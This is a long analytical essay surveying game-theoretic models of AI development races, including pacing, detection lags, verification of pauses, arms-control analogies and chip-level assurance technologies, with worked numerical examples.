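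A developer can trust itself more than its rivals without being vain, because it sees its own safety work every day, including the problems it caught in time, but sees only what its rivals publish. Two equally careful companies could therefore each believe that it was the more careful one. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely and OpenAI's complaint that it doesn't know what standards other laboratories follow would both fit this pattern. But neither company quantified its confidence in itself or its doubts about others, so the size of this gap in trust is a guess.

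### More competitors, and a competitor that binds itself

The examples so far have given developers only two choices, to race or to slow down. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are divided among more firms, more of the total goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

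They also find a critical number of firms above which firms race even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Below that number, each firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach, Dziuda explains that a firm can't escape a catastrophe by staying out of the race. This is close to the reasoning behind Tan's "suicide region."

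The base example produces the same behaviour if each developer values disaster at −60 instead of 0. When its rival races, a developer expects −20 from slowing and −16 from racing, so it races despite expecting a negative payoff. If both had slowed, each would have expected 44.5.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then do more safety work alongside its capability work. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk of disaster in a market of two or three companies.

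An earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025), casts doubt on the result about the number of firms. In that model, the danger comes from having two competitors instead of one, and additional players make everyone less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. If this model is closer to the truth, a merger between two cautious companies would achieve little while a reckless third carried on.

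Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that a firm can gain by convincingly committing itself to more safety work and a slower pace. Its competitors should slow down in response, which can leave all the firms better off. This differs from the usual view that a firm loses by slowing down on its own.

The example of the spreading doubt helps explain how a commitment to slow down could work. When estimates of the danger ranged from 39% to 59%, everyone raced, though only 8% of developers would have raced against a rival that was certain to slow. If one developer made its restraint certain, the other 92% would have no reason to race. A developer that puts the danger at 50% would then expect about 44 from committing, compared with 20 from racing along with everyone else. It would still lose badly if its rival were one of the 8%. The commitment would fail completely if its rivals had the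 exaggerated self-trust described above, because each of them would expect 72 from racing past it.

The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Anthropic's announcement that it would postpone a training run until January was much more specific than a general promise to be careful, but a company can change its schedule again without telling anyone.

### Can rivals know too much about each other?

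Even if ignorance makes developers race, giving them more information can make the race more dangerous, as it often does in the model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level set by chance and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

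In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster. A team can add at most 1 to its score by abandoning safety. Capability therefore usually decides the race if it ranges from 0 to 4 across teams, but if it ranges only from 0 to 1, abandoning safety can make up for any lack of capability.

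The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Range of capability | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

A race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, but that isn't realistic because teams would have to be unaware of even their own. If teams know their own capability, also knowing their rivals' makes the race more dangerous when winning depends much more on capability than on cutting corners. It can make the race safer when capability matters less and the teams are not bitter enemies.

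A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. Such a team wins only if its rival is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. If each team also knows the other's capability, a strong team will take large risks whenever its rival is close behind, and two strong teams can easily be close in capability.

In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. In the paper, a race is "decisive" if a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart and cut safety drastically if they are close together. The second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races.

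In the main simulation, where enmity is high, openness about capabilities makes the race safer only when decisiveness, or how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning, is below 6. At 6, a state has about a 65% chance of winning if its lead is one-tenth as large as the most it could gain by abandoning safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the route to the technology becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States was moving towards a secret crash programme. On this view, openness about capabilities helps early in a race but becomes dangerous near the end. People who disagree about how close AI is to a decisive breakthrough will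 therefore disagree about whether developers should publish their progress.

There are historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so accurate information might have prevented much of the build-up. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 had the opposite effect. This public and truthful demonstration by a close rival persuaded President Eisenhower to give priority to a satellite programme he had been content to leave behind schedule. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they are a weak test of it.

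In another of their results, each side spends less on safety if the eventual loser's tests can also cause a disaster, because each side then controls less of the total risk and benefits less from its own caution. This is discouraging for AI companies, which all release models long before anyone wins the race.

Both models are about knowledge of *capabilities*. Players can't see how cautious a rival is being before making their own choice, and neither model includes a checkable agreement. The results therefore give no reason to hide evidence of restraint, but they are a reason to be careful with disclosures such as OpenAI's perplexity figures, which could show a close competitor how little it needs to do to catch up. But Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy about capabilities can get in the way of building trust, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites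 a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

An inspector could avoid part of this problem by reporting only what a rival needs to know. For example, the inspector could confirm to OpenAI that Anthropic's postponed training run had not begun, and would not have to reveal how good Anthropic's unreleased models were.

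## Can rivals keep to a slower pace if they see each other's progress?

In most of the models so far, each player makes one choice and can't change it, but real developers can watch each other and change speed. A developer could slow down this month, see whether its rival does the same, and speed up next month if it doesn't. In principle, this could keep the pace slower without any contract or regulator, because neither side would gain much by cheating if the other noticed quickly.

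In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out when two firms would keep to a slower pace if they could see each other's progress. They assume that the firms care only about profit.

### A race without a finish line

At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of all its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't affect. If g is 0.5, safety work keeps up with a firm that develops at half speed.

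There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at some hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Fudenberg and Koh write the hazard rate as λ(D), where D is the leading firm's distance above the threshold:

λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ₀ + φ(D) if D > 0

Here λ₀ is a jump in danger at the threshold, and φ is a further danger that can grow with distance above the threshold, but never at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If a firm pauses when its model is already above the threshold, the model stays dangerous until safety work catches up.

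Before any disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ)

where Aᵢ is its own capability and Aⱼ its rival's. The number α measures how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β how fast its rival's progress eats into it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Without the danger they would have no reason to slow down. The firms also discount future profits at a rate r, and neither ever wins the race outright.

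Fudenberg and Koh focus on two plans. Under the racing plan, a firm develops at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a firm that is ahead may race a little further and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the firms are tied, they race up to the threshold and then move along it at speed g. If they are tied slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them.

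### When is a slower pace worth it?

The simplest case has a constant hazard λ above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level and exactly on it.

If both pace, each firm's profit grows at the rate g(α − β) and there is no danger. For every 1 of profit a year at the start, the discounted total is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profit grows faster, at α − β, but the firms might lose everything at any moment. That risk works like an increase in the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if

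r − g(α − β) ≤ r − (α − β) + λ

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by pacing. If g is 0.5, α − β is 0.1 and time is measured in years, it equals 0.05, or 5% a year. Profits then grow by about 10% a year in a race and 5% at the slower pace, so the firms prefer to pace only if the race carries a hazard of at least 5% a year.

With a discount rate of 15%, pacing is worth 10 times the firm's initial yearly profit. Racing is worth 14.3 times that profit at a hazard of 2%, exactly 10 times at 5%, and 6.7 times at 10%.

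AI companies hope for much faster growth than this. If racing doubled profits every year, α − β would be about 0.69 and the hazard would have to reach 35% a year. That figure is too high because the model assumes such growth lasts, which it couldn't. But it suggests that firms thinking only of profit would tolerate a lot of danger during a boom. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would be more willing to pace if they also cared about the harm a disaster does to others.

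Delay can also make a slowdown unattractive. Suppose the hazard is 10% and the firms are level but already above the threshold. They must pause to get back to safety, and they bear the full hazard while they wait. With the numbers above, they would accept a pause if they were up to about 1.6 units above the threshold, where it would last a little over three years. If they were further above it, they would rather race for ever, even though both would have chosen to pace if they had started at the threshold.

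### Would either firm break away?

As in a prisoner's dilemma, it isn't enough that both firms prefer pacing. Each must also resist breaking away while the other paces.

If the firms see each other's progress immediately, this second test is no harder than the first. Fudenberg and Koh show this with a simple threat in which both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and both race forever after any departure. A firm that breaks away gets no head start because its rival responds at once, so it ends up in a joint race, which it already likes less than joint pacing. In the example, a hazard of 5% is therefore enough for both tests.

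The threat to race if a rival races has to be believable, even though racing puts the firm itself in great danger. Consider a firm that is on the threshold and slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the firm slows to the speed of safety, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth. When both firms slow, each recovers some of this loss because the other's progress hurts it less, but a firm that slows alone recovers none of it. It gains only a period without danger, which ends when the rival passes it. It will therefore keep racing if the hazard is below (1 − g)α. With α at 0.3 and β at 0.2, this second cutoff is 15%.

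The two cutoffs divide races into three kinds. (When the hazard changes with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make a joint race worth the same.)

| Hazard | In the example | Plans that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 5% | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 5% to 15% | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 15% | Only pacing |

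Below 5%, both firms prefer the race, so they face no dilemma. Each can guarantee itself at least the value of a joint race by racing, whatever its rival does. If the outcome is bad, it is bad for people outside the firms.

In the middle range, the firms again face a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, in which one firm is on the threshold and slightly ahead. By their formulas, slowing down is worth about 0.370 to the leader if the rival stops racing once it catches up. If the rival keeps racing, slowing down is worth 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 the leader would get by racing from the beginning. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do after catching up, and the leader can't determine that by slowing down first.

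The "only pacing" result is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only a plan to race in *every* situation. A firm with a lead would sometimes do better to slow down, but if the firms are level and one slows alone, the other still sets the level of danger. This argument of Tan's also holds in the version of the model with hidden progress, which applies a looser test of equilibrium. In that version, two level firms can be stuck in a race however high the hazard is.

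If profits grow quickly enough (r + λ < α), both firms can earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. The example meets this condition at a hazard of 10%. But taking turns carries a risk of disaster that pacing avoids. Firms that can watch each other well enough to keep a bargain may therefore choose one that serves their own interests better than the public's.

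### What makes pacing easier

Faster safety progress helps because the firms then give up less growth by keeping to the speed of safety. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%.

A higher hazard can also help rivals keep to a slower pace by moving the race from the first row of the table to the second or third. Evidence that raised both firms' estimates of the hazard could have the same effect.

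A firm's patience matters only if the danger grows with distance from the threshold. In that case, racing firms reach the most dangerous levels last, and an impatient firm gives those later years little weight. If the danger is constant, the discount rate cancels out, as in the calculation above.

If the hazard is constant, enough safety research would end the race by itself, because both cutoffs fall towards zero as g approaches 1. But Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger starts at zero at the threshold and grows in proportion to the distance past it, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the fastest possible development. Rapid safety progress means that developers give up little by pacing, but it also makes racing less dangerous, because the racers pull away from the threshold more slowly.

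In the example, with g at 0.5, racing stops being an equilibrium once the hazard grows by about 9 percentage points per unit of distance. As g approaches 1, that threshold falls to 1.5 points. If the hazard grows more slowly than that, two firms could still race because each expects the other to, however good the safety research is.

### When progress stays hidden

Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each firm sees the other's progress as it happens. In reality, a developer may have a model for months before anyone outside knows what it can do, so they add a lag, L, between building a model and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the model, and it earns no money and poses no danger.

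A firm can now speed up from g to 1 in secret. Its rival sees only older models, so it keeps to the slower pace. By the time the rival finds out, the first firm has a lead of L(1 − g). The rival then speeds up too, but with both at top speed, it never closes the gap. In the example, a four-year lag gives the first firm a lead of 2 units, which makes its profits about 49% higher than in a level race for as long as there is no disaster.

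At a hazard of 10%, pacing is still worth 10. Breaking away is worth 6.7 if the rival notices at once, 9.1 with a lag of four years, and 11.1 with a lag of eight. It becomes the better choice at some lag between four and eight years. Under the paper's formula, these are the longest lags at which the firms can keep to the slower pace.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag (years) |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
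| 5% | 0 |
| 6% | 1.0 |
| 8% | 3.1 |
| 10% | 5.8 |
| 12% | 9.6 |
| 14% | 18.5 |
| 15% or more | Any |

The lags are long only because profits in the example grow slowly. If all the rates were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long, and at a hazard of 60% a year the rival would have to find out within about five weeks.

At 15% or more, the lag doesn't matter, because a firm would not gain by breaking away from a pacing rival even if the rival never found out. Below 5%, both firms would rather race, so even perfect visibility doesn't help. Visibility can change the outcome only between 5% and 15%, where too long a lag turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms still prefer joint pacing, but each would now break away.

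Firms can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress before deployment, as long as they commit to doing so. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator such as METR could reveal this progress by tracking a company's internal research. They think their model might also fit competition between the United States and China, though a government may find it harder to see inside a rival state than inside a company.

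Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities often made the race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this result, but teams in their model choose a level of safety only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players always have time to respond, so visibility mainly removes the gain from cheating. Which model is the better guide depends on whether a developer can still respond after discovering a rival's advance.

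### When stopping is permanent

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but doubted that anyone could enforce it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026) starts from this exchange.

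In this model, a firm that stops can never start again, and the danger comes from building more advanced technology, not from having it. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop no later than the point where a firm would stop even if it believed its rival was standing still. At that point, a firm is willing to stop first because its rival will see this and stop too.

If firms take long enough to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can be an equilibrium, and a disaster is then certain to happen eventually. A firm that stops first may wait so long for its rival to respond that stopping isn't worth it. Faster detection removes this outcome, but each firm would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, so both tend to race for too long. Under some further conditions, the expected overshoot is at most proportional to the average detection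 delay.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might never stop. If firms think this is likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they think it is very unlikely, two firms that are willing to stop almost always do. For probabilities in between, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects the other to do.

More transparency can make this middle case worse before improving it. When detection gets somewhat faster, a firm loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops, so firms that would have stopped unconditionally may start to wait instead. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is faster still. Having an evaluator report twice a year instead of once might therefore do some harm, even if weekly reports would do a lot of good.

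### Why reciprocity fails near the finish

The race in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) has a finish line, unlike the previous two. Whether rivals can keep each other careful depends largely on how far away the finish line is.

Two developers race through a series of rounds, and the first to finish wins a large prize. In each round, a careful developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1. A careless one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its gains. The two also share a small income each round in proportion to their speed. Some developers are always careful and some never are. Others are conditionally careful: they take care in the first round and then copy their rival's previous move. In a simulated population of 100, developers tend to imitate those who do better rather than calculate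 an equilibrium.

When the finish is close, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two developers share the prize whether both are careful or both are careless. If both are careless, they get there s times as fast but run a chance p of disaster, so their expected gain is s(1 − p) times as large. Both are therefore better off if both are careful when p is above 1 − 1/s.

But a careless developer that meets a careful one wins the whole prize. If a careless developer meets careless and careful rivals equally often, it does 3s(1 − p) times as well as a careful one, so carefulness spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When carelessness makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. At any risk between them, developers end up careless even though they would all be better off being careful.

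Conditional care needs the same 78%, because a developer that is careful for just one round falls behind a careless rival and can't catch up by copying it afterwards.

A conditional developer matches a careless rival from the second round on, so it loses only the first round, which matters little in a long race. Two conditional developers stay careful throughout. By the formulas of Han and colleagues, with the values used in their figures and no regulator to catch anyone, unconditional care spreads only if the risk is above 64%, while conditional care spreads if it is above 25%.

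This is similar to the result about hidden capabilities. A conditional developer always learns what its rival did one round late. That delay hardly matters in a long race, but it makes reciprocity fail in a short one. Han and colleagues add that announcing that AGI is imminent may itself speed up the race and reduce safety, because developers who believe the announcement have less reason to rely on reciprocity.

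The number of developers also matters, because a larger group is more likely to include a careless one, which then wins the race. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) report in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* that the range of risks at which everyone is careful without outside help disappears as the number of developers grows.

That paper offers a remedy for races with a close finish. Developers may pledge to be careful, and if they break the pledge, a rival or an institution punishes them by slowing them down. Developers who refuse to pledge may take risks openly, but those who pledge then stop being careful when racing against them. Han and colleagues prefer this to punishing all risk-taking, because a regulator may not know whether a given race is dangerous enough to need slowing. The scheme still requires somebody who can detect a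 broken pledge and slow the developer down, and it's not clear who could do that to a leading AI company, let alone a state.

### What the models leave out

The developers in these models are identical and agree about the danger. Neither model covers a case where one developer thinks racing carries a 30% risk and its rival thinks 50%. A follow-up to the evolutionary model, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), however, gives some developers more influence than others by placing them in a network.

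Disagreement would be especially awkward under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, under which firms race while they are *below* the safety threshold. Nobody knows where the real threshold is, so a developer that estimated it to be higher than its rival did could race in good faith, and the rival would see this as a breach.

Neither model lets a developer improve safety for everyone. Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, and Han and colleagues treat care only as a burden on the developer who takes it. When Anthropic moved engineers from capabilities to safety work, these models would have included the slower development but not any benefit to safety research. If that benefit is large and rivals can use the results, slowing down is worth more than the models imply. However, safety researchers may need to study the most advanced AI systems, in which case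 slower development would also slow their research.

The assumption that a hidden AI model is harmless is also doubtful. Fudenberg and Koh themselves cite a May 2026 METR report on the risks of AI agents that companies use internally. If unreleased models can cause a disaster, a secret race is more dangerous than Fudenberg and Koh assume. That gives developers another reason not to cheat, but it also means the public may be in danger before anyone outside the companies knows the race has started.

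Perhaps most importantly, these models assume that a developer's information about its rival may be late but is never wrong. In practice, an evaluator might mistake a large safety experiment for the start of a new training run. If the developers had threatened to race forever after any departure from the slower pace, one such mistake would end the slowdown permanently. A more forgiving threat would let the slowdown survive the mistake, but it would also reduce the penalty for real cheating.

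## How reliable and how fast must checks on a rival be?

Even a check that makes mistakes, and misses a lot of cheating, can change what a developer should do.

Suppose a developer in the base example thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival will slow down. That is below its trust threshold of about 57%, so the developer plans to race. An inspector then checks the rival. The inspector always passes a rival that is slowing down, but also passes a racing rival with probability q.

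If q is 0.5, then out of 100 such rivals, 40 slow and pass, 30 race and pass, and 30 race and fail. Of the 70 that pass, 40 are slowing, which is 57%. In general, a pass raises the developer's trust to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q)

and this is at least 57% if q is at most 0.5. A check that catches half of the racers is therefore enough.

The check is only just good enough, though. Three in seven of the rivals that pass are still racing, so the developer is taking a reasonable gamble but is far from safe. A developer that starts with less trust needs a much better check.

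| Trust before the check | Share of racers the check must catch |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 20% | 81% |
| 10% | 92% |

How reliable a check must be also depends on how dangerous racing looks. A developer that puts the danger from a lone racer at 42% instead of 50% has a trust threshold of 88%. If it starts with 40% trust, the check has to catch 91% of racers.

Repeating a weak check can help. Two independent checks that each catch half of the racers together catch three quarters. But a rival that has hidden a data centre from one inspector will probably hide it from the next too, so the second check may add very little.

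A check that raises false alarms has to catch more of the racers. If it wrongly fails one in five of the rivals that are slowing, it has to catch 60% of the racers instead of 50%. When a rival fails such a check, the developer's trust that the rival is slowing drops to 18%, so the developer will race against some rivals that had kept their word.

### When a check needs a threat behind it

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the example, even a perfect check on the rival is useless on its own, because a developer that knows its rival is slowing still gets 56 by racing and only 47.5 by slowing.

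A check on the developer's *own* conduct can change this if getting caught leaves the developer worse off. Suppose the two developers agree to slow down, and each will race as soon as it catches the other racing. A developer that cheats gets 56 if nobody notices and 20 if its rival finds out early enough to join the race on equal terms. Complying gets it 47.5, so cheating is worse on average if the chance of getting caught is above about 24%. The threat to race is believable because a developer whose rival is racing gets 20 by racing and only 14 by slowing.

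A penalty could replace the threat. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine worth more than 17 makes cheating unprofitable, provided someone can collect it.

Imperfect verification can therefore suffice in both games, as Katzke and Futerman claim, though in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs a response or a penalty. The response has to come in time, because a developer that cheats keeps most of the 56 if its rival finds out too late to catch up.

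### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long a country would have to respond and how that time changes during a pause. In the main example, two countries agree to stop capability research for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader is six months ahead and has AI that can automate machine-learning engineering.

The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly resumed development. Gan puts this at 12 months, twice the lead. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which is picking up what the leader has already worked out. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to pick up, so its final progress has to come mostly from its own research.

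If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u) / δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. With diffusion about four times as large as own research, the catch-up time is about twice the lead. In the full model, where research speeds up over time, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

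A check is useful only if it finds a secret advance within the response window, which is the time a country has to act before the advance becomes decisive. Gan calculates this window as the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. In the main example, the restart time is zero.

The pause stops capability research, but both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute (the chips, data centres and electricity available for AI) doubles every six months. A follower that cheats after two years therefore has the same gap to close as one that cheats on the first day, but 16 times as much compute. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this, because the gap between them stays the same during the pause.

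A fixed rule for inspections can therefore stop working partway through an agreement. Inspectors who need ten months to find a secret programme are fast enough at the start. But a follower that cheats after a year overtakes the leader in less than nine months, before the inspectors find the programme.

### When monitoring becomes too expensive

Gan's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1. With these numbers, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating no better than complying.

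Inspections turn up evidence of cheating at random moments, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is

1 − e^(−mw)

With a 12-month window, a system that takes an average of 31 months to find a secret programme is good enough. By month 24, the system has to be about twice as fast.

Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from pausing jointly instead of racing. At the cost Gan assumes, the countries can afford to deter cheating only while the window is longer than about 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9, and a voluntary agreement no longer works after that.

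| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's initial progress | 8.0 |
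| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

By month 31.8, so little of the pause is left that the leader will restart on schedule before a cheating rival could overtake it. The game no longer applies at that point, so cooperation doesn't break down.

Matched safety research makes the pause safer, so both countries gain more from keeping the agreement, will pay for more monitoring and have less reason to cheat. In Gan's model, safety research has no effect on capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that some safety research does affect them, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements that also improves their performance. If a lot of safety research is like this, two countries could keep the agreement and still advance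 their capabilities during the pause.

All these dates depend on assumed payoffs and an invented scenario, much of it taken from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. The follower is also so weak that its own research only matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute, so it depends almost entirely on diffusion. Two leading American companies would be much more evenly matched, and the window may be too short for them from the start.

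The main example also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. But if the leader restarted after the full 36 months, it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Being passed is therefore decisive only if the follower can do something important with a temporary lead.

Gan's payoffs are based on lower risks than those in the accompanying scenario, where a race begun at the start of the pause carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather stay paused than race, so monitoring can't deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly, which makes the leader's threat to join one more believable. With the scenario's risks, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

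Deterrence is also a low standard, because a country that cheated despite the minimum level of monitoring would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring and, at Gan's prices, cost more than three times what each country gains from the pause. A government could accept the lower standard if it believed its rival would respond to incentives, but probably not if it feared the rival was reckless.

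The exact months deserve little weight, but the mechanism behind them is more convincing. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, the same lead gives less and less time. The AI Futures Project's own plan has the United States and China pausing for five years. Over that time, monitoring would have to become much cheaper or faster, or the countries would have to stop adding chips.

### Inspectors can see too much

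Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses up, but not the damage inspectors might do with what they learn. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this damage is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but not so much that the other side would rather use the information to attack or out-arm it. No deal is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than a country can safely allow.

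Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and monitoring would never have to be perfect. Lack of trust alone therefore can't explain why arms control is rare, because a country with nothing to fear from inspectors could let them in.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, so its obstruction of the most intrusive inspections did not mean it was cheating. It obstructed them because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Because of the obstruction, the inspections never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war.

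Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count them without anyone's cooperation. Most Cold War agreements between the superpowers likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why AI is an especially hard case. It compares 24 technologies on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armies and economies use them. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is fairly isolated, so countries could accept close inspection without exposing much else. Warships are the opposite, since they share shipyards with many other vessels but are easy to tell from cargo ships.

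AI has neither advantage, because military and civilian systems may differ only in their code, and both may be part of almost everything a country wants to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe put such technologies in a "dead zone" for arms control, along with cyber weapons and anti-satellite weapons. They suggest that governments agree to limit behaviour instead of capabilities. A country doesn't need to inspect a rival's models to see whether the rival has attacked its power grid, but it would find out only after the damage was done.

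Their argument is about limits on military AI. A general pause avoids part of the problem, because if all large training runs have to stop, inspectors don't need to know which ones are military. But they still need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as serving customers or safety research, that uses the same chips.

A company has similar reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspector who can confirm that OpenAI isn't training a new model may also learn how OpenAI trains its models, which competitors would want to know.

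Countries have sometimes restricted inspections to reduce the damage they can do. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a set period. A time limit would suit a pause in AI poorly if Gan is right that monitoring has to become more intensive over time.

Politics can also make governments accept risks they would normally refuse. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead adversaries to make agreements, some with light monitoring and others with intensive verification.

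### Letting the chips do the checking

A different reply is to have a machine inspect and report very little. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor would check what goes into and out of the chip against agreed rules, such as a maximum size for training runs. A sealed enclosure would disable the chip if anyone tampered with it. Because the check happens on the chip, a rival could learn that a data centre had kept to the rules without learning what it was working on.

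Ammann helped write the technical reports that the article recommends, so the article isn't an independent assessment. It does acknowledge that the most private method, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true, still needs too much computation for most AI work.

The rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of those reports, suggest that two hostile blocs could each build a security processor for the same device, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Inspectors could also take apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. That is well above the 24% and 32% chances that deterred cheating in the earlier examples, provided that the test recognises a compromised device.

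Inspectors would still have to track chips, because older chips without the processor would remain in use, and a government could claim that some new ones had been lost in transit when they were really in a secret data centre.

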